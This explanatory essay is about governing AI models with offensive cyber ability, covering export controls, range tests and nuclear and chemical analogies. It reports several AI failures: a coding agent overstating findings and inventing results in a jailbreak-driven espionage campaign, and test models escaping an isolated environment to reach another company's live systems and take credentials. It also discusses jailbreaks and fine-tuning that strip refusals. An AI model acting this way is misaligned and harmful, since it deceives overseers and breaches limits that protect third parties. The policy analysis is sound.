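# Governing AI models with offensive cyber capability, and how technical standards become law and audit criteria

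## What cyber-capable AI models are and how they are supplied

A cyber-capable AI model is a general AI model that can find security flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or break into computer systems with little human help. These are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code, and companies sell them mainly for ordinary work such as writing and programming. They became better at attacking software as they became better at building it. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. According to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to write exploits. The paper attributes the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised, which also made the model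 better at repairing software.

An ability like this is dual-use in the broad sense that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. In the narrower sense, the term covers goods with both civilian and military uses, such as nuclear equipment and encryption, which governments have decades of practice in controlling. In 2026, developers and governments turned to some of the same controls for AI models. Developers vetted users, government institutes tested models before release, the United States imposed an export restriction, and China drafted one. How well these controls suit AI models depends a good deal on what finding a flaw involves and who holds the model after release.

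### One flaw from discovery to repair

PrintDesk, an invented program, lets hospitals send documents to shared printers. Each document arrives over the network with a header that gives the length of its title. PrintDesk sets aside 256 bytes of memory for the title, then copies in as many bytes as the header declares, without checking that this number is 256 or less. If a sender declares 5,000, the program writes 4,744 bytes past the end of that space, overwriting whatever the computer keeps there. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone misuse software. It could go unnoticed for ten years because real documents have short titles.

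To find such a flaw, a researcher reads the code, or probes the running program if the code is secret. A researcher who suspects that the check is missing can confirm it by opening a test document with an oversized title, which crashes PrintDesk. Security researchers call such an input a proof of concept, because it shows that the flaw is real and that the finder can trigger it at will. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview follow these steps in much the same order. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and run the program to test its guesses. To save effort, the model first ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. At the end, a fresh copy of the model judged whether the bug report was real and worth attention.

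A crash stops the hospital's printers, but an exploit, meaning working code or a method that takes advantage of the flaw, can do much more. Here the finder chooses the 4,744 surplus bytes so that they overwrite the place where the computer looks up its next instruction. PrintDesk then runs the finder's code with all of PrintDesk's permissions. Modern operating systems make this harder, and a real attack often has to chain several flaws together. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that what worried them most about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn flaws into building blocks for an attack and combine them into a complete one.

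Defenders also write exploits, often to show a busy maintainer (the person or company that looks after a program) that a bug deserves attention this week. In *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advertised the model to security teams partly on its ability to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. So the attacker and the defender read the same code, send the same test document and may build the same exploit. The difference comes at the last step, when the attacker runs it against a hospital and the defender sends it to PrintDesk's maintainers. A defender can often stop at the crash, because the repair is to add one missing check, which doesn't require an exploit. But up to the last step the two could send a model identical requests, which is a large part of why these models are hard to control.

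The flaw is a zero-day as long as PrintDesk's maintainers do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. Definitions vary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *zero day attack*, requires only that the vulnerability was previously unknown, without specifying to whom. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of flaws, collects several common definitions in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*. Some require that the vendor is unaware of the flaw, while others require only that no fix exists.

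Defenders usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to the maintainers and withholding the details while they work on a fix. Carlini and colleagues promise to publish their details no later than 135 days after reporting a flaw. PrintDesk's maintainers add the check and release a corrected version, called a patch. The hospitals remain vulnerable until they install it. Meanwhile, the patch reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old and new versions, see the limit of 256 and work out the attack. The flaw is now an N-day, meaning that it is public and has a fix but can still be exploited on every machine without the fix.

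In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call this interval the patch gap and show that defenders could once tolerate it because attackers often took weeks to exploit a patched flaw. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit from a patch to Firefox's JavaScript engine in just under an hour. The Firefox fixes in that test were public for a median of 19 days before the release that included them. An attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the code and avoid detection.

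### Who holds the weights

Everything a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so controlling a model largely means controlling who has its weights.

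A developer can keep a model's weights private and use the model only inside the company. It can also host the model on its own servers or a cloud company's, so that outsiders can send requests and get answers without receiving the weights. Programs usually send these requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. Or the developer can make the model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, treats these options as points on a spectrum, with conditional releases in between, and places the critical boundary where the public can get the weights.

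In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) object to the common practice of calling open-weight models "open source", because most are released without their training data or training process. They also stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host keeps a set of powers over a model after release but loses all of them over any copy that is downloaded.

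| What the developer may want to do | Hosted model | Open-weight model, once others have copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See how people use it | Can monitor requests | Sees nothing of private copies |
| Cut off one user | Can close the account | Can at most try to enforce the licence |
| Tighten safeguards or repair a fault | Can update the model for everyone at once | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
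| Withdraw the model | Can switch it off | Can stop offering the file, but existing copies go on working |

A host can withdraw a model very quickly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. one day in June 2026 and began removing two models from all customers that same day. A licence provides much weaker control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, which were allegedly used for military purposes anyway.

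The contrast is slightly weaker in practice. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors. Cloud companies also host models from developers that publish weights. Z.AI, for example, sells through AWS, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A cloud company can police its own service, but closing that service would not affect copies elsewhere.

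The ability to run open-weight models independently worries regulators, but many users want it. A hospital or a country that runs its own copy does not depend on a foreign company's servers or on a foreign government's permission. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models to states without a frontier developer as one hedge against losing hosted access. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can inspect and adapt such models and run them on their own machines when responding to an attack.

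### Safeguards, jailbreaks and distillation

Safeguards are measures that limit what users can get from a model. Some are built into the weights through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests such as one to break into a particular hospital. Others run on the host's servers, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and checks on users' identities. A host can remove safeguards for a test, as Xiao and colleagues did with Anthropic's public models. A measurement of what a model can do therefore means little unless readers know whether the safeguards were on.

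When a developer publishes a model's weights, the filters, monitoring and account checks are not included, because they run on the developer's servers. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone who downloads them can undo it by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on even harmless, commonly used datasets unintentionally weakened refusal training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards of released models as relatively easy to remove.

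Users of a hosted model cannot retrain it without the host's help, but they can try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Jailbreaking is easier because attack and defence overlap. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group got Anthropic's coding agent to carry out most of an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group did this by passing the work off as defensive security testing.

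Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of it, and suspects that no provider can now prevent them all. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Developers respond by layering safeguards, hoping that monitoring will catch misuse that refusal training fails to prevent. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for its model Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks and shut them down. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this for copies that others run.

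People can also copy a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). In the classical method of 2015, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible answer. Someone who distils through an API has only the outputs to work with, as *DistillGuard* (2026) explains. Those are often enough for distillation to be useful, and developers openly use it to make smaller and cheaper models.

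Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, weakens the host's control when outsiders do it without permission. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) measures such an attacker by the number of calls they can make to the teacher and the number of distinct prompts they have. A host can try to limit the calls, and it can return less detail, for instance by hiding the model's reasoning. But once the student exists, the host cannot shut it off, and the student's owner may publish its weights.

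### The organisations involved

The developer trains the model, tests it and chooses how to supply it. Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general models. A cloud provider rents out the computers and often also sells access to the model. Selected defenders could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. A cloud provider that sells access can also check customers and close accounts.

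A regulator makes or applies binding rules. The United States has no single regulator for AI models. The Commerce Department licenses exports of commercial technology. An executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigns the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber-defence agency CISA to design a voluntary review of models. A testing institute measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, but its results restrict nobody unless someone with legal power acts on them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 by two such institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

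A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), convenes experts to agree on requirements or methods, which it publishes as a technical standard. Companies can choose whether to follow the standard unless a law, a contract or a regulator requires it. An auditor checks a company against stated criteria, which may come from a standard, a law or the company's own promises, and must be independent of the work being checked. Auditing differs from the work of a testing institute because an auditor can find that a developer followed every procedure it promised without learning anything new about what the model can do.

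One organisation can have several of these roles. Google, for example, develops models and runs a cloud service. The Commerce Department contains both the office that licenses exports and NIST, which writes standards and houses the US testing institute.

Most controls on cyber-capable models date from a few months of 2026. On April 7, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large increase in capabilities. On June 2, President Trump signed an order on voluntary model review. On June 12, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, but it revoked the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump,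 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On October 16, China published a draft export list covering 23 AI technologies, including the weights of models above certain thresholds.

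## Is an AI model a dual-use item or a cyber weapon?

Governments license the export of many civilian goods because an army or a weapons programme could use them too. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) sets the rules for these "dual-use items". According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, they include software and technology, and have both civil and military uses. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government guide, gives computers of a certain capacity and the Ebola virus as examples.

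Almost any laptop meets this definition, so the definition alone restricts very little. An item usually needs a licence because it is on a control list, which describes items in technical detail. Unlisted items can need a licence too, for instance when the authorities warn an exporter that a buyer may want them for chemical weapons. Much of the EU's list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty countries agree on what to control. They keep one list for munitions and another for dual-use goods and technologies, and each country writes the lists into its own law.

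President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used "dual-use" in the broader sense, which isn't specifically military. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general AI model with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. Safeguards did not exempt a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

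No treaty defines "cyber weapon". Thomas Rid and Peter McBurney's 2012 article *Cyber-Weapons* defines it as computer code used, or designed to be used, with the aim of threatening or causing harm to structures, systems or living beings. The closest equivalent in export law is an entry on the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list for software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations. Both definitions depend on what someone intended the code to do.

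### Five test cases

A network scanner sends messages to the addresses on a network and lists the machines that respond and the software they run. A penetration-testing kit combines scanners, exploits and remote-control software so that testers can break into a client's network as an attacker would. The exploit in the table could be the one for PrintDesk, the hospital printing program with the missing length check. The last two rows show the same large cyber-capable model before and after someone removes its refusals.

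| | Dual-use item (EU) | Dual-use foundation model (2023 order) | Cyber weapon (Rid and McBurney) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network scanner | Yes | No | No, since it only looks |
| Commercial penetration-testing kit | Yes | No | Only if someone uses it to do harm |
| One working exploit | Yes | No | Yes in an attack, no in a bug report |
| Model that refuses to write exploits | Yes | Yes | No |
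| Same model without refusals | Yes | Yes | Depends on why someone removed them |

The EU definition covers everything in the table, so the lists matter much more than the definition. Wassenaar's dual-use list has an entry related to intrusion software, but it covers the tools that build, deliver and command such code, so it could cover those tools without covering the exploit itself.

The weapon definition separates the cases better, but it depends on intent, which nobody can determine by inspecting a file. ARTEX is a framework that uses AI agents to probe networks for weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, it and five similar frameworks began as legitimate testing tools, and attackers then adopted them. The security firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 hosts, but these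 counts don't distinguish legitimate testers from attackers.

The "specially designed" criterion also works poorly for general models. Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, so a rule based on design purpose would not cover one of the models that prompted the debate.

The refusing model also differs less from the unrestricted version than it appears to in the table. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. And the people who run a model without safeguards are often government testers. The 2023 order sensibly counted what a model could do after an easy modification, so both versions fell under the same rule. This approach requires someone to measure that ability and set a threshold for how much is too much.

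### The case for weapons-style control

Under weapons-style control, a government decides who may have an item and forbids others to get it. Some writers already put AI in that company. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, describe advanced AI as having crossed a threshold, from commercial software to technology that people view as a strategic national asset. But plenty of important things, such as electricity, are not under weapons-style control. For a cyber-capable model, the argument needs five premises:

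1. The model adds materially to the harm that attackers can do.
2. Lawmakers can mark off the dangerous item from ordinary software.
3. Those who hold the item can keep it from others.
4. Those denied the item cannot soon get an equivalent.
5. The restriction costs defenders less than it costs attackers.

Restricting access to a model prevents little harm if attackers gain little from using it. If no one can define which models are dangerous, the restriction will either cover every good programming assistant or miss the dangerous models. If the weights leak or resellers pass on access, it will constrain only the people who obey it. If a rival publishes an equally capable model four months later, the restriction will have delayed access to that capability by four months. And if hospitals and software maintainers lose more from the restriction than attackers do, it makes things worse even if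 it works in every other respect.

All five premises are matters of degree. Four months can be useful if maintainers use them to fix flaws, so even a weak fourth premise may still support a temporary restriction. Other policies depend on fewer premises. The case for spending more on defence, for example, needs only the first, because faster patching helps whether or not anyone can keep the model from attackers.

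Wassenaar's criteria for choosing dual-use items include several that correspond fairly closely to the first four premises: how much the item matters to military capability, whether governments can specify it clearly and control its export effectively, and whether buyers can get it from countries outside the Arrangement. None corresponds to the fifth, perhaps because a factory that cannot buy a machine tool loses business, while a hospital that cannot use a cyber-capable model may lose some of its protection.

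The other premises depend on the first, because if it is false there is nothing to control. The first premise combines the claims that the models can do serious damage and that attackers do more damage with them than without them.

### The Zero Energy test

The strongest evidence of what the models can do comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every completed run. No model had completed an AISI range simulating a small, weakly defended company network until Mythos Preview did in April.

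Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, helped review the security architecture. The corporate, management and research parts each have a separate system of accounts and permissions. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines. Unlike the April range, Zero Energy has no route in deliberately left for models to find.

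Each model started on a machine with standard hacking tools and access to the network, but no login credentials or internet access. Its instructions contained only the goal of recovering the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's built-in administrator account. The hash would give the model administrative control of the network's Windows systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's Zero Energy range, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished; an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. To get past the hardened services, the models ran experiments, combined what they learned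 across systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen anything similar in its earlier ranges. It had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and the models beat it the first time AISI used it.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Protective software ran automatically, but no human or AI defenders watched the network or responded. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. This was a gap because the test was about obtaining a credential. The systems also lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards.

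The most important flaw was a misconfigured router. It let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI describes this as starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence about what these models can do once an attacker has a foothold, but much weaker evidence about whether they can get one. In the next version, AISI plans to test separately how models perform when they start inside the network and when they start outside it.

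AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money, better supporting software or a human guide might have helped the models further. That is reasonable for this range, but it does not carry over to a company with a good security team, which the test lacked. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh also noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

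Tests on real software and hardware also found a jump in performance, though a less complete one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class.

So the models can do serious damage, at least on networks that nobody is monitoring. The second half of the premise is harder to establish, because skilled people also break into networks without the models, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. But each run in the test cost $168, so an attacker who fails can afford to try again, or to try a hundred other companies.

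### What attackers have done with AI

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best-documented case of attackers delegating most of their work to AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a Chinese state-sponsored group built software around Anthropic's coding agent and had it do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The agent scouted targets, found and exploited vulnerabilities, collected passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data. People intervened at only a few decision points.

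The group got into only a small number of its targets, which were in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Its tools were mostly open-source and unsophisticated, and the model overstated findings and invented results, so the operators had to check its work. The orchestration and the volume impressed independent analysts. For the first premise, this is evidence that a model can save a capable group a lot of labour, but not that the group reached anyone it could not have reached otherwise.

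By late 2026 the technique had spread well beyond one state-backed group. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on a November post in which the NCSC described an increase in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. The attackers used frameworks such as ARTEX with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. ARTEX was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC found that the frameworks work faster and search more exhaustively than human attackers without such tools, and that they are cheap to run at scale. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

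The same post contains the main evidence on the other side. None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited, such as leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, were new, and the NCSC judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly conclude that, in the campaigns up to mid-2026, AI lets attackers exploit existing gaps at greater scale but does not yet give them access where basic security is sound. The NCSC's annual figures for all cyberattacks, with or without AI, are consistent with this. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services.

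There is at least one exception, and it involved no attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment, had reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. On the way they obtained credentials and found a previously unknown vulnerability. Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably treat this as a failure of containment. But a model's discovery of a new flaw has already been part of a real intrusion, so any reassurance drawn from attacks' use of familiar weaknesses may not last.

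The finding about good practice doesn't defeat the first premise, because the premise concerns harm to organisations as they are. An attacker who can try more organisations does more damage, even if good practice would stop the attacks. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly says that attackers can now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations used to get away with. Good practice has also become more demanding. Haigh now advises patching within hours, but older industrial equipment may be hard to patch at all.

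The finding does weaken the argument that this harm justifies restricting the best models. The attacks that the NCSC described relied partly on cheap open models, and their targets had left basic security gaps open. A licence requirement for GPT-6.2 Astra would have stopped few of them. Better customer checks might have reached the illegal resellers, but not the attackers running open models on their own machines. The most alarming test results, by contrast, come from frontier models with their safeguards off. The attacks and the tests may soon involve similarly capable models, because Haigh expects open models with comparable cyber abilities during 2027. That would strengthen the first premise and weaken the fourth.

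The evidence so far supports the first premise well for speed, cost and volume. The evidence for new kinds of attack on well-defended organisations is limited to laboratory tests and one accident.

### Whether "weapon" is the right word

Even if the first premise holds, calling the model a weapon could still be a mistake. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, made this objection to the June 2026 directive that restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. US arms-export rules govern "defense articles", such as weapons systems and military hardware, along with their technical data. R Street argues that a general-purpose service for hundreds of millions of users does not fit that category.

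R Street's argument is slightly wrong on the law. The Commerce Department's rules for commercial and dual-use technology are separate from the rules for weapons, so the government could restrict either model without calling it a weapon. R Street is more persuasive about what prompted the directive, which was a report that someone had jailbroken Mythos. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak was essentially a request to read some code and fix its flaws. A researcher who reviewed the findings called these the questions that "normal defenders would ask AI". If that is right, a government that thought of the model as a weapon mistook defensive work for an attack.

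*A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026) cautions that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. It discusses bills before the US Congress that would put different people in charge of frontier models. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt them, and a bill from Senator John Kennedy would give a similar power to private actors. The FRONTIER Act would rely on the Commerce Department and independent auditors, and its supporters argue that AI governance should not end up "buried inside the national security apparatus". Someone who already thinks of models as weapons will favour the security department before asking whether it can judge a model, or what everyone else loses when a model is taken offline.

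Woodward and Rogoyski object to how much of the press wrote after the Hugging Face intrusion that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", because the phrase drew attention away from the people who had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Calling a model a "weapon" can have the same effect, because it places the danger in the model rather than in how people deploy it.

Supporters of control can reply that a control can attach to one capability, so they don't need to call the model a weapon or restrict all its uses. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. Before releasing Astra,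 OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. A threshold like this can trigger extra precautions about hacking while people continue to use the same model for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

A control can also apply to particular users or uses. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company flags as potentially high risk. Export law has long had comparable rules on end use, which can require a licence for an otherwise ordinary item because of what the buyer plans to do with it.

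This answers most of the objection for hosted models, as long as the host can tell which users are dangerous, but that may get harder. Anthropic's security researchers found that the highest-risk actors can be identified by the techniques they ask for, but they expect this to become less reliable as AI-enabled techniques become more common. They think the better sign will be the software that attackers build around a model to link the stages of an attack. Attackers can run that software on their own computers, so the host sees only the requests the software sends to the model.

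The reply mostly fails for open-weight models. Nobody can adjust refusals for one user of a downloaded copy, and the file contains the ability to write exploits along with all the model's other abilities. To keep that ability from spreading, a government has to restrict the publication of the whole model.

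## Nuclear, chemical and gene-synthesis controls

Governments can restrict access to some dangerous items much more easily than others. They have tried to restrict nuclear material since the 1950s, toxic chemicals under a treaty in force since 1997 and, much less firmly, made-to-order DNA. All three have large civilian uses, so governments cannot simply ban them. The controls depend on what an inspector or a supplier can check, and whether they can be applied to AI depends on this too.

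### Counting nuclear material

Reactors and bombs can both use uranium, but at different concentrations of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, typical reactor fuel contains 3.5 to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium usually contains 90% or more. Raising the concentration, called enrichment, is difficult and expensive enough to be the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside reactors, but using it in a bomb requires separating it from the used fuel.

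Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. In return, countries with nuclear weapons promise to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology (Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). The sharing depends on safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article III of the treaty also restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that do not comply with safeguards (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). This gives countries that want reactors a practical reason to accept inspections.

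IAEA safeguards consist mostly of accounting for nuclear material. NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains that each country measures the nuclear material its facilities receive, produce, ship and lose, and reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with plant records and their own measurements. Between visits, they rely on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 104 kg, either the measurements are wrong or 6 kg is missing.

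The IAEA judges such a gap against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they are not the smallest amounts that can explode. Critics still consider them far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight. The missing 6 kg would then be about six significant quantities instead of less than one.

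### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but they saw only the declared areas, which covered little more than a quarter of the site. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council authorised them to look elsewhere, and they found nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported (Thorne, 1992, *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*). That is almost forty times the 10 tonnes that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, estimates that the hidden weapons programme involved about 20,000 people and cost $10–15 billion.

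Enrichment on this scale is hard to hide from inspectors once they are on site. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, they noticed a huge electricity supply and many identical distribution cabinets. These were consistent with a plant for separating uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier. The difficulty was getting in. When guards at a military camp refused entry, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Its nearly one hundred heavy vehicles were carrying enrichment equipment.

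The accounting had worked for the material Iraq declared, most of which inspectors soon located, but failed for everything else. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared locations, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Countries have to accept it separately. Figures for 2024 from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, show that 137 countries with full safeguards had a protocol and 45 did not. The IAEA was ready to conclude for only 75 of the 137 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

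Iraq had also built what Thorne calls a "highly successful procurement network" for buying equipment abroad. Governments, not the IAEA, license exports, and many coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group already had a list of purpose-built nuclear items, and in 1992 it added a list of dual-use equipment, such as precision machine tools.

None of this can force a country to cooperate. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 until February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025). In June 2025 the agency's board found Iran non-compliant, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran then had 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. The IAEA has since lost track of the stock, according to an EU statement to the board. Iran was still refusing access in September 2026, according to the UK government's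 *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

Even so, the inspectors could tell other governments how much material to worry about. They could not do this for stolen model weights, because a thief takes a copy and a stocktake would find nothing missing.

### Banning chemicals by purpose

Industry uses some toxic chemicals in amounts too large to track every kilogram, so the Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals based on what they are intended for. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion, and it also covers chemicals that haven't been invented yet.

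The convention also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and which sites the OPCW inspects. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons. The thresholds and notice periods below come from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies that expect a visit.

| Chemicals | Civilian use | Declared sites open to routine inspection | Minimum notice |
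| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1, such as sarin | Little or none | All production facilities | 24 hours |
| Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | Limited | Those handling more than 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Large | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Often large | Those making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours |

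The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification rules, published by the OPCW, limit each country to one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. Members may trade Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals only with each other, which gives a country with a chemical industry a reason to join.

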